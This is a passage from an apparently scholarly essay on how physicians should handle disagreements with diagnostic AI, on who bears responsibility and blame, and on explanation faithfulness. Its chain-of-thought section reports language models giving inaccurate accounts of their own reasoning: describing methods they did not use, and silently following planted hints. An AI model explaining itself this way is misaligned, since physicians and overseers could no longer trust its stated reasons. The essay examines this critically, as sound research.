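3. **The physician can read an assessment of the evidence into the output.** If a person insists that something is true but refuses to say why, others can give in or hold their ground, but they cannot debate it. Disagreements about taste are similar, because the reasons are private. A meaningful disagreement may have no solution, but it must at least be open to debate. Kempt and colleagues infer that a physician must be able to understand how the system's diagnosis came about. A negative result can qualify too, for instance if the system rejects a diagnosis because the evidence falls short of an established standard.

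4. **The physician breaks the tie.** When one of two people settles a disagreement on her own authority, others can hold her responsible for the result. Nobody can hold a system responsible, and a wrong decision does not affect it, so it should not have the last word. The physician has what Kempt and colleagues call the "prerogative to be wrong".

5. **Rejecting the system's diagnosis requires reasons.** This is the ethical duty behind the disputed shift in the burden of justification, and a physician has it even though she is in charge.

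The first two conditions change when one side is a machine. Two colleagues can each admit that the other has a point and that they might be mistaken. A system can do neither, so the physician alone must judge whether each diagnosis is reasonable. The closest substitute for a system admitting its limits is an estimate of how uncertain its output is, or a warning that the patient differs from those in its training data. The framework requires neither, though either would make the second condition less one-sided.

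The argument for the fourth condition proves less than Kempt and colleagues want. If nobody can hold a system responsible, some human has to answer for the diagnosis, but it does not follow that this human must decide each case. A hospital could require a biopsy for every flag of a certain kind and answer for that rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for such indirect control. A better argument for letting the physician decide is that she may know relevant facts the software never receives, such as the patient's frailty or fear of bleeding.

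### Conflict as a prompt to inquiry

The framework treats conflict as an opportunity. Kempt and colleagues quote John Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), which calls conflict "the gadfly of thought." Dewey writes that conflict drives people to observe, remember and invent, and shakes them out of passivity. He concedes that it does not always have this effect, but holds that there is no reflection without it. He adds that once people recognize this effect, they can use conflict systematically. Dewey extends this idea from conflict in nature to conflict in human thought, and Kempt and colleagues extend it to conflict between humans and machines.

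On this view, a disagreement serves its purpose if it leads the physician to look at the case again, repeat a test or consider a third diagnosis, regardless of which diagnosis turns out to be correct. The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study seem to have used disagreements this way.

Dewey's claim that reflection requires conflict is too strong for medicine. A careful physician can question her diagnosis when everyone agrees with it, and Jongsma and Sand think she should. Physicians can also face too much conflict. In the earlier screening example, the physician and the system disagreed about 2,600 of 10,000 women. Nobody could investigate all of those cases properly, and a physician who tried would probably stop using the system, like the dermatologist who gave up on a tool because it marked so many things.

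The Deweyan view is also hard to reconcile with the distinction between meaningful and meaningless disagreements. A conflict that turns out to come from a malfunction can prompt excellent inquiry, since inquiry is how the physician discovers the malfunction. But the view does help explain why the third condition matters, because a flag with a stated reason gives the physician something specific to check, rather than just a prompt to look again.

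### One case that passes and one that fails

Suppose a system flags a mammogram and reports a line of tiny calcium deposits that were not visible two years ago. New deposits in a line can be a sign of early cancer. The radiologist sees them too but thinks they lie in the wall of a small blood vessel, where they would be harmless. Early deposits in a vessel can be hard to tell from suspicious ones.

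This disagreement is meaningful. Both readings are reasonable, and the radiologist knows she could be mistaken about such small deposits. She can see what the system's result is based on and can compare the old mammogram with the new one. She also knows that a magnified view would help settle the question, since it might show whether the deposits follow a vessel. If that view is still unclear, she decides, and she can write down why she thinks the vessel is the better explanation.

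The radiologist whose flagged area looks like ordinary dense tissue is worse off. Her software shows an overlay but no finding, and her only reason to doubt the flag is that she reads the image differently. Kempt and colleagues describe a merely perceived disagreement in almost exactly these terms. The case fails the third condition, which also keeps her from properly assessing the first, because she does not know what she would be calling reasonable.

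Kempt and colleagues class such meaningless disagreements as mistakes or malfunctions, but that does not seem right. The flag may respond to a real sign of cancer that the radiologist cannot see, and her own reading may be as good as anyone's. Neither reading need contain an identifiable error, but she has no way to weigh one against the other. It is better to say that a conflict can be faultless without being meaningful. She still has to decide and give her reasons, so the fourth and fifth conditions apply to disagreements that fail the third.

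### Evidence that only the machine can obtain

A physician cannot check radiomic measurements of texture that her eye does not detect, so radiomics seems clearly to fail the third condition. Kempt and colleagues call this worry rather theoretical, for two reasons.

One argument is that the physician chose to use the method. If she instructs a system to analyse an image in ways she cannot, she should expect a variety of results, including some that she thinks unlikely. Because she used the system intentionally, a surprising result can then count as one side of a meaningful disagreement. But she can expect to be surprised without understanding the surprising result. If deliberate use were enough to meet the third condition, nearly every opaque system would meet it. Often the physician has not even made the choice, because the hospital installed the software.

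The other reason is that physicians use radiomics when they have no other way to obtain evidence at that stage. They have no opinion yet for the result to contradict, and the result helps them form one. This argument is convincing for a physician who has no other evidence, but it does not cover one who already thinks a lump is benign, based on its shape and the patient's history, when the radiomic analysis classifies it as malignant.

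It might be simpler to treat a radiomic result as a laboratory test. Physicians routinely receive blood results that do not fit their diagnosis, and they ask how often the test is wrong in similar patients, without expecting an explanation of the individual result. If that is an acceptable way to handle a conflict, a physician can sometimes weigh an output without assuming that the system has assessed the evidence.

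### Whether an interpretation is enough

The third condition also conflicts with what Kempt and Nagel, two of the framework's three authors, wrote shortly before about second opinions. They held that a physician who interprets a system's output is supplying the reasons herself, and concluded that an interpretable model can provide additional evidence but not an independent check on the first opinion. Yet under Kempt and colleagues' framework, a disagreement counts as meaningful if the physician can "read an evidential assessment into the diagnosis", which sounds like what Kempt and Nagel had found insufficient.

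The two positions can be partly reconciled. Kempt and Nagel asked whether a system could replace the colleague who gives a second opinion. The later framework only has to establish when a system's output deserves serious consideration, for which a lower standard is appropriate.

Even so, the standard may be too low, because people can read reasons into almost anything. If the parrot says "rain" while dark clouds gather, its owner can easily connect the two, even though the parrot has not assessed the weather. Similarly, a radiologist who sees an overlay on an irregular patch of tissue may assume that the irregularity triggered the flag, when the network responded to the scanner's mark just beside it.

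Kempt and colleagues also use a more demanding formulation, in which the physician can *understand* how the diagnosis came about. A physician who believes a plausible but wrong explanation does not understand this. On this stricter reading, the explanation has to correctly describe what produced the output. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. Whether current explanations are faithful is an empirical question.

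### Heat maps

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, describes a heat map as faithful if it marks every region that substantially influences the model's output and no others. Looking at a map is not enough to tell whether it is faithful. Adebayo and colleagues, whom the study cites, found that some methods for making heat maps can be insensitive to the model's parameters, so a map may look sensible but have little to do with the network it is meant to explain.

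A heat map that covers the tumour is not necessarily faithful to what the network relied on. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that classify brain tumours on MRI scans, an ordinary one and one trained to concentrate its heat maps on the tumour. They used three tests of faithfulness, which measure how the output changes when parts of the image are removed or added. Concentrating the maps on the tumour improved one score from 0.73 to 0.78, worsened another from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better) and left the third at 0.57. The maps may therefore match a radiologist's expectations better without being more faithful.

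Some heat maps do pass such tests. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) checked whether maps overlapped with the abnormality more than with control regions, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. All the medical vision-language models, which process images and text together, failed at least one of these three checks, while conventional classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all. A radiologist cannot get such results by studying the overlay, but a hospital could ask the developer for them.

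### Reasons stated by a language model

A language model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and a physician may take this as an account of how the model reached its diagnosis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should assume this without further checks. They examined 1,000 recent papers that use such chains and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on them to make a method interpretable or safe.

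Barez and colleagues require that the answer depend on the steps an explanation states and that the explanation leave out nothing important, though it need not report every calculation. They also ask for sound reasoning, while acknowledging that a model could faithfully report bad reasoning. In one of their examples, researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the described method was valid, but the model had not used that method.

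*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models explained each answer in up to five steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed in only about 10 percent of cases, which they consider a likely sign that many of the stated reasons had not produced the answer.

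This inference is weaker than it looks, because good diagnoses often have more support than they need. A physician who diagnoses a pulmonary embolism from breathlessness, chest pain, a fast heartbeat and a CT scan would not change her mind if someone hid the chest pain, although it was one of her reasons. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time cannot show how several steps work together. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But each model had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly before the removals, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

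Their experiment with hints is harder to dismiss. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases, and their accuracy dropped from about 90 percent to between 15 and 27 percent. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem, and a model may well treat a blunt hint as an instruction. Still, a physician who types "I think this is reflux, do you agree?" also supplies a hint. If the model agrees and lists findings that support reflux, she may mistake an answer based largely on her own suggestion for independent reasoning.

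Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the medical facts in exam questions, for instance by turning "mild" into "severe" or altering the patient's age. In 72.9 percent of these cases, the models' stated reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. When a question about *acute* mountain sickness was changed to *chronic* mountain sickness, one model still reasoned about the acute form. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the changes and judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5 percent of them, so keeping the answer was not usually an error in itself. But a physician who read the reasoning would have thought that it was based on the facts in the question.

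The figure comes from 11 open models, most of them small, and ranged from 26 to 96 percent across them. Afolabi and colleagues tested models from 2025. Current models may do better on both kinds of test, but a good diagnostic record would not show that they do. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that a model's correct answers to clinical questions often depended *less* on its stated reasoning than its incorrect ones did. This may be because a model can answer familiar questions from memory, without needing the reasoning it writes down.

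### Whether unfaithful reasons are useless

A physician can benefit from a stated reason even if it did not produce the diagnosis. If a language model justifies a diagnosis of embolism by pointing to a clot on the scan, the physician can check the scan. If the clot is there, it supports the diagnosis, however the model reached it. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study seem to have used the model's step-by-step reasoning in this way.

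Faithfulness matters more when the physician wants to know whether the output is a malfunction. A model that reached its diagnosis from her own hint, or from a mark left by a scanner, can still list true and relevant findings. She can confirm every finding without discovering that the system has added nothing to what she already knew. The list may also omit evidence against the diagnosis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly notes that in formal evaluations, a checklist can confirm that a model's reasoning is complete and correct without showing that it led to the answer. Testing that requires changing something, such as the input, and seeing whether the answer changes.

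A physician can do a simple version of this herself by asking the model again without mentioning her diagnosis, or by deleting the finding it relies on most and seeing whether its confidence drops. An unchanged answer would not prove much, for the reason given above, but a model deserves less trust if it cites the clot and its confidence stays the same without that finding.

A heat map gives the physician much less to work with than written reasons do. It makes no claim about the patient that she could verify, so it is useful as an explanation only if it faithfully shows what influenced the network. The third condition should therefore be stricter for heat maps than for written reasons, a distinction that Kempt and colleagues had little reason to make in 2022.

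### Accurate but opaque systems

A strict version of the third condition could harm patients. Suppose a hospital has followed up 100 conflicts in which an opaque system reported cancer and the physician disagreed, and biopsies found cancer in 70 of the women. If physicians had treated these outputs as malfunctions because nobody could interpret them, and had sent the women home, they would have missed 70 cancers to avoid 30 unnecessary biopsies. Although the framework does not forbid the use of such a system, it would encourage physicians to ignore the system's disagreements by classing them as meaningless.

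Kempt and Nagel argue that reliability cannot take the place of an explanation, even if a system has to reach a high standard of precision before it is certified, much as a physician has to qualify. They say that a system behaves but does not act, and that only actions have reasons behind them. However likely the system is to be right, the physician still has to make her own diagnosis, or nobody will be responsible for it.

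This shows that the physician cannot hand the decision over, but it does not rule out using the system's reliability as a reason. If she advises a biopsy because 70 of the last 100 women in this situation had cancer, she has acted for a reason and can answer for both the act and the reason. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who otherwise insist on the primacy of clinical judgement, agree that a clinician who declines to use a tool proven to reduce errors needs a justification. They add that accuracy across a population does not settle whether or how a result applies to an individual patient.

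The original idea of meaningful human control accepts opaque systems more readily than the framework it inspired. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that systems based on probabilities can satisfy tracking if they are reliable enough for the purpose. But the program that detected snow shows that this reliability must hold up when circumstances change. A hospital that tests a system only on its own patients and scanners may be measuring how well the system recognises the scanner. It should also test the system on healthy women from the clinic with the sicker patients and on women with cancer from elsewhere, because in these groups the mark no longer indicates who has the disease. The hospital can run this test without understanding the network's calculations.

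It therefore seems better to let a physician satisfy the third condition either by checking the reasons that come with the output or by relying on a record of how often the system was right in similar conflicts, provided that the system has been tested under varied conditions. Kempt and colleagues' looser wording might allow the second option, since a flag with a known 70 percent chance of being right is a kind of assessment of the evidence.

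The second way gives her less help with what to do next. The radiologist in the calcium deposits case knew that a magnified view might resolve the disagreement. One who knows only that the system is usually right has no specific question to pursue and may have to go straight to a biopsy. For rare diseases, the hospital has seen too few conflicts to keep a useful record, so she may have to rely entirely on reasons she can check.

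## Responsibility and blame after a wrong diagnosis

A radiologist can meet every condition for meaningful disagreement with the system and still miss a cancer. She then has to answer for her decision. It is less clear whether she deserves blame for it, or whether she would deserve less blame if the system had agreed with her.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have excused people who lacked control over their actions or did not understand them. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, state the two conditions of moral responsibility in their modern form. A person must have control over the action and must understand it and its likely consequences well enough. Losing control through recklessness is no excuse, and neither is ignorance that comes from negligence.

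A diagnostic or treatment system can weaken both conditions. Habli and colleagues give the example of AI Clinician, an experimental program for treating sepsis. It uses 48 features from the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour period. The physician controls and understands her decision whether to give them, but she does not control how the program interprets the data. It might rely on an abnormal blood result that she would dismiss as a laboratory error, or recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. She also cannot follow how the program derived the dose from the record.

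In these examples, physicians lose less control than Habli and colleagues suggest, because a physician who sees that the patient is overloaded with fluid can refuse to give more. Her control and knowledge are not enough when a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one.

Habli and colleagues also describe a dilemma in which the system adds little if the physician always works out her own answer, but she follows it blindly if she does not. This seems too stark, because in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first still improved their answers after seeing a model's analysis.

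### Whether anyone is responsible

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical "deferential radiologist" who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he follows it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

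Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for such a death. Matthias gave the original argument for a "responsibility gap" in 2004:

1. People cannot fully control or predict a machine that learns its own rules.
2. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control and predict it sufficiently.
3. Sometimes, therefore, no person is responsible for what the machine does.

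The argument for a responsibility gap concerns what the machine does, but it was the radiologist who decided against a biopsy. Di Nucci therefore holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. Others reject the gap because they think no one did wrong. If a system is right in 97.5 percent of cases and the profession accepts that rate, they consider the remaining errors a tolerable risk.

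Lang and colleagues answer that the accepted standard may be too low. They also point out that the radiologist used the system to work out what to decide, rather than handing over a decision he had already made. They find it strange that this collaboration should make him bear all the blame.

Distinguishing between answering for a decision and being to blame for it resolves much of the puzzle about responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not to blame, but he ought to apologise and explain what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be behind it owes no such explanation. Giubilini adopts the philosopher Kiener's account of the difference, which is that drivers have a duty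 to guard against hitting people, while nobody has a general duty to guard against breaking vases.

Physicians have a duty to protect their patients from harm, so the radiologist who deferred to the system is answerable for the death even if he is blameless. He might give a satisfactory answer by showing that the system was right more often than he was. So there is no gap in answerability. A gap in blame is troubling only if somebody deserves blame but nobody can be blamed. If the developer, the hospital and the radiologist all took proper care, there may be nobody who deserves it.

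However, the radiologist's answer may not be good enough, because he could be right to trust the system's diagnosis but wrong to think that it settled whether to do a biopsy. Suppose the system had been right in 90 percent of similar conflicts. There would still be a 10 percent chance that the tumour was malignant, and a biopsy would be worthwhile if a missed cancer were more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

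### When the physician absorbs the blame

The opposite worry is that the physician will be blamed unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a "moral crumple zone" the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system.

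Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* that software companies sell systems meant to influence clinical decisions, but insist that the clinician makes the decision. They doubt that clinicians can be relied on to spot bad advice, because hospitals buy these systems to find what clinicians cannot. When a system contradicts a clinician, she may be unable to tell whether it is wrong or has found something she missed.

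In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues make the same point about the law. They compare the clinician to the driver of a Tesla who must take over from the car's Autopilot at any moment. In many collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the impact. A hospital normally pays the damages for its employees' negligence, but a court must first find the clinician at fault. Clinicians involved in a harmful error can also suffer depression, anxiety or worse. Learning from the error often helps them recover, but an opaque system may leave them little to learn.

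The comparison with the Tesla driver makes the radiologist seem more helpless than she is, since she can look again, ask a colleague or order another test. It fits better if she has so many images to read that she can spend only a few seconds on each flag. In that case, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set her workload.

If nobody clearly deserves blame for a diagnostic system's part in an error, people who want someone to blame will probably blame the physician who signed the report.

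### The prerogative to be wrong

Kempt and colleagues argue that the physician alone decides and answers for the diagnosis, and that she has a "prerogative to be wrong" if she has reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis. They do not think her responsibility shrinks when a system takes part, because it belongs to the physician's role. For this reason, they consider debates about sharing responsibility with machines often fruitless in medicine. They think the physician may deserve less blame, however, if she and the system agree on a wrong diagnosis and neither has made an operating error.

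Kempt and colleagues compare two physicians who both reach a wrong diagnosis, one after consulting a system and the other after refusing to. The one who consulted it seems to deserve less blame, because she fulfilled her duty to consider as many perspectives as the clinical process allows. They even suggest praising physicians who use such systems in line with legal and ethical guidelines.

The comparison is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one about agreement. The physician who consulted the system did her duty whether she agreed with its diagnosis or rejected it after careful thought. She is less to blame because she sought and weighed more evidence. The comparison also assumes that the system was worth consulting. A physician who ignored a system known to fail on patients like hers would have done nothing wrong.

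Kempt and colleagues conclude that it does not seem plausible for "physicians alone" to remain "fully blameworthy" for a diagnosis reached with a system. This could mean that the physician was careful and so deserves little blame, or that somebody else deserves part of it. The first can be true without the second, since a careful physician may deserve no blame even if the developer is also blameless. If both were careless, the developer's carelessness does not lessen the physician's.

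### Four physicians

Four equally competent radiologists each study a mammogram with equal care and read it as normal, but the system flags it. According to each hospital's records, 20 of the last 100 women in this situation had cancer. All four radiologists use the earlier threshold of 20 percent, which is based on counting a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Each case is therefore exactly at the threshold, and either decision is defensible. Two radiologists follow the system and order a biopsy, and two override it.

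| Decision | Outcome | Expected number per 100 women | What the radiologist owes the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed and right | The biopsy finds cancer | 20 | An explanation of the result |
| Followed and wrong | The biopsy was unnecessary | 80 | An explanation, and regret for the needless procedure |
| Overrode and right | The woman avoids an unnecessary biopsy | 80 | Her reasons for rejecting the flag |
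| Overrode and wrong | The cancer goes untreated for a year | 20 | Her reasons, an apology and help with what follows |

Both decisions cause the same harm on average. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as one unit of harm, following the flag in 100 such cases causes 80 units, and overriding it causes 20 × 4, or 80 units.

The four radiologists had the same evidence and took the same care, so none deserves blame and all deserve equal credit for their work. Many people would still praise the one who found the cancer and condemn the one who missed it. Of the two who overrode the system, one was right and the other wrong only because they happened to have different patients.

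Suppose the radiologist who overrode the system and was right had closed the alert without looking at the image again. She deserves more blame than the careful colleague who missed a cancer, even though her own patient is well. She will probably never be blamed, because a healthy patient has no reason to complain.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* defines it as judging a person morally, and correctly, partly for things beyond her control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel showed that people judge others for what they could not control all the time, even though it seems unfair.

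One solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Zimmerman, among others, is that luck changes what a person is responsible for but not how much blame she deserves. Someone who attempts murder and fails may be as blameworthy as a murderer, though only the murderer is responsible for a death. Similarly, two careless radiologists are equally to blame, even if only one is responsible for a missed cancer. This view fits medicine well because it explains why the unlucky radiologist owes an apology that her lucky colleague does not.

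Some evidence also suggests that blaming people for bad luck is partly a mistake. In the experiments on criminal cases in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, participants blamed people more when the outcome was bad, but the effect was only about half as large when each participant judged both the lucky and the unlucky case. Seeing both apparently made them notice that the conduct was the same. The outcome still influenced how much punishment they wanted, so the experiments do not show that people consider outcomes irrelevant.

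*Better to Be Lucky Than Good*, a study of how clinicians and patients talk about outcomes, notes that clinicians may use bad luck as an excuse when the real cause was an error or poor work. The radiologist who missed the cancer can fairly call herself unlucky only if her care and reasons stand up to examination.

### A reason to agree

Kempt and colleagues' claim about blame creates a problem for their framework, which was meant to free physicians to disagree with the system. If a physician deserves less blame for an error when the system agreed with her, she has a reason to confirm its diagnosis to protect herself.

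A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could affect patients. As before, a biopsy is worthwhile from a probability of 20 percent. An unnecessary biopsy brings the radiologist 1 unit of blame. Missing a cancer that the system flagged brings her 10 units, but missing one that the system also missed brings only 2. If she wants to minimise her expected blame, she will order a biopsy when

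probability of cancer × blame for missing it > probability of no cancer × blame for an unnecessary biopsy

After a flag, the radiologist has an incentive to order a biopsy if the probability of cancer is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. When the system reports a normal image, that incentive exists only above 1/3, or about 33 percent. A woman with a 14 percent chance of cancer would therefore have a biopsy she should not have if the system flagged her image, and a woman with a 25 percent chance would go without one she needs if it did not. The law may strengthen this incentive, since mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had rejected a correct flag.

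The problem remains even if Kempt and colleagues reply that they reduce blame only for physicians who agree with the system after a careful process. If a careful physician deserves no blame for wrongly rejecting the system's diagnosis, one who agrees with it cannot deserve less. If the physician who rejects it does deserve blame, her prerogative to be wrong gives her little protection.

### Judging the process

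The best reply is to judge how the physician decided and ignore how the case turned out. On this view, agreeing with the system does not in itself reduce blame, but it can still matter as evidence. Suppose a radiologist reads an image as normal before she sees the system's output, and the system agrees. She now has better grounds for sending the patient home, so she deserves less blame for not ordering more tests. If she looked at the output first and went along with it, the agreement gives her much weaker grounds, so agreeing for the sake of it would not reduce her blame.

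Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, propose a "principle of confidence" for cases where a physician misses a cancer because the system did. She may normally rely on the system, just as members of a surgical team rely on one another to do their jobs. She has a duty to contradict it if there are concrete signs that it is wrong, or if she is using it for something it was not approved for. They admit that a physician has to examine the output to notice such signs, so their rule cannot free her from checking it.

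The rule protects careful physicians who follow the system. Without similar protection for those who carefully override it, following it would remain the safer choice for physicians. A fair version would treat either decision as reasonable unless there were concrete signs that it was not.

Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge a process fairly, though. According to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, reviewers who know the correct diagnosis overestimate how likely it was at the time. *Investigators are human too*, a study of patient safety investigations, found that people assigned staff more responsibility when the outcome was more severe, although they did not consider the incident more avoidable. A hospital could reduce this bias by hiding the outcome from reviewers and mixing in cases that ended well. Reviewing those cases would also identify some radiologists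 who were careless but whose patients were not harmed.

### Sharing responsibility with developers and hospitals

Smith and colleagues argue that companies that set out to influence patients' care owe those patients a duty of care. They hold a company responsible for a harm if it acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A developer that knows its system often misses cancers in women with breast implants, and does not warn hospitals, clearly meets both conditions. A developer that tested its system thoroughly and disclosed the results could also foresee some errors, but that alone hardly makes it blameworthy.

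Lang and colleagues want hospitals and developers to take responsibility whether or not anyone is at fault. Hospitals and their staff would be responsible for explaining results to patients and making up for harm, and developers for anticipating errors and preventing their recurrence. The deferential radiologist would tell the family that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry to have failed in his duty. The hospital might help with the costs, and the developer would use the error to improve the system.

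They describe this as "forced supererogation", meaning that accepting responsibility is especially praiseworthy and refusing it is wrong but not blameworthy. This is hard to accept in this form because people usually deserve some blame for knowingly doing wrong without an excuse. The lorry driver example suggests a simpler explanation. The radiologist owes the family an apology because he had a duty to protect the patient, and the hospital and the developer owe something because they chose to use or sell a system they knew would sometimes fail.

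Sharing responsibility would not automatically remove physicians' incentive to agree with the system. If the developer took part of the blame only when physicians followed a false output, agreeing would become even safer for them. A hospital could avoid this by supporting physicians after every careful decision, whether or not it matched the system's advice. For the same reason, the insurance schemes that Lawton and colleagues discuss, in which clinicians and software companies would pool the risk, would need to cover errors made by following the system as well as errors made by overriding it.

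Lawton and colleagues also suggest designing systems that make no recommendation. A program for diabetes could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and the physician and patient would then choose one together. This approach seems promising for treatment but less so for diagnosis, because a system that puts the probability of cancer at 47 percent contradicts a physician who puts it at 14 percent, even if it recommends nothing.

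### What patients and physicians say

Patients largely want a physician to be responsible for the decision. In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, a survey by the World Endoscopy Organization, 75.5 percent of patients supported using AI to help analyse images, and 92.3 percent thought the endoscopist should remain responsible for decisions. The question does not distinguish being responsible for a decision from deserving blame if it goes wrong, so the result is not evidence that patients would blame a careful endoscopist.

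In interviews for the Belgian study *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients were more willing to accept errors by physicians than by AI, apparently because a physician is an identifiable person who can explain what happened. Of the 51 patients who completed the study's questionnaire, 28 were unsure about AI tools or unwilling to use them, and about half of those 28 rated accountability for errors as a high concern. The review *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* similarly found that patients were unsure whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would answer for a system's mistakes.

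Many physicians accept responsibility and some insist on it. One participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, said that an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". Another thought developers were responsible for limiting false positives and testing their tools properly. In *Many roads lead to Rome*, Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 physicians at a hospital in Ghent, many of whom wanted to keep "final responsibility". Some wanted to stay in control, some thought the physician must always know what is going on, and others wanted to protect their professional autonomy. They seem to have been talking mainly about the authority to decide rather than the blame that may come with it.

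Estimates of how many clinicians worry about being blamed for a wrong diagnosis vary widely. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys with 275 respondents, in which the share concerned about accountability for misdiagnosis ranged from 12 to 85 percent. The pooled figure was 38 percent, but it is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 9 to 73 percent.

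A radiologist in the Belgian study said the software is "not worth the money" if radiologists still have to supervise everything and keep all the responsibility, and that it would be better if the developers took responsibility.

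## What to do when the disagreement remains

Judging a physician by how she decided assumes she had a sensible way to decide. Suppose she has checked the patient's file and the image for errors, checked whether the system is suitable for this patient, found no problems, and still disagrees with the system. Pozzi and colleagues discuss three policies that ethicists and regulators have proposed: she could defer to the system, overrule it, or call in a second physician. They add a fourth, which is to leave the disagreement unresolved while she gathers evidence or adjusts the treatment.

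They test the policies on their embolism case, in which the PE-TER system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a small clot and Dr. Parker prefers monitoring without drugs.

### Deferring to the system

If Dr. Parker deferred, the patient would get the full dose. Deferring is quick, and it leads to better decisions on average if the system is right in most disagreements of this kind.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay (text posted by the investment firm Khosla Ventures), claims that generative AI already matches or beats physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatments that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. The essay argues that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together. According to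 Medical Economics, this would mean that physicians who oversee AI might make care worse.

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of prostate cancer diagnosis from MRI scans, provides some evidence for this. Doctors with AI support did better than doctors without it but worse than the AI alone, because they followed it too rarely. Performance feedback did not significantly help. But the pooled answers of several doctors who had used the AI could outperform the AI alone. So the essay's claim may hold for a single physician who has the final say but not for other ways of combining human and machine judgments.

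The argument gives Dr. Parker little reason to defer to PE-TER, which performs only about as well as clinicians. If she deferred, she would be giving a risky drug to a patient with a history of bleeding, based on a comparison with healthier patients. If the patient bled, she could explain only that the system had recommended the drug.

A policy of deference also stops physicians from correcting the system's errors. In the trial described earlier, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, even though nobody had told them to defer.

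### Letting the physician overrule it

If Dr. Parker overruled PE-TER, the patient would get monitoring and no drugs. Unlike PE-TER, she has seen the patient and heard about the earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. Overruling is also fast and makes it clear who is responsible for the decision.

Regulators and professional bodies support this policy. Pozzi and colleagues quote the EU AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association (AMA), all of which call for humans to be able to override a system. None of the quoted texts specifies when a physician should override a recommendation, so she complies with them whether she overrides every one she dislikes or never overrides any.

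Pozzi and colleagues warn that a human can also be wrong to override a machine. They cite the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where someone overrode a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They had to look outside medicine because hardly anyone has documented patients harmed in this way. The analogy is imperfect because theme park staff can check for a stalled carriage, while Dr. Parker cannot check which treatment will turn out better.

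In practice, the bigger danger may be that physicians rarely use their power to overrule the system. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a Lancet article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to a cursory approval. Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things that van de Sande and colleagues think physicians need if their judgment is to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Dr. Parker probably has all four, but a radiologist who has a few seconds for each flag lacks the time to assess it, even if she has a formal right to overrule it.

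### Calling in a second physician

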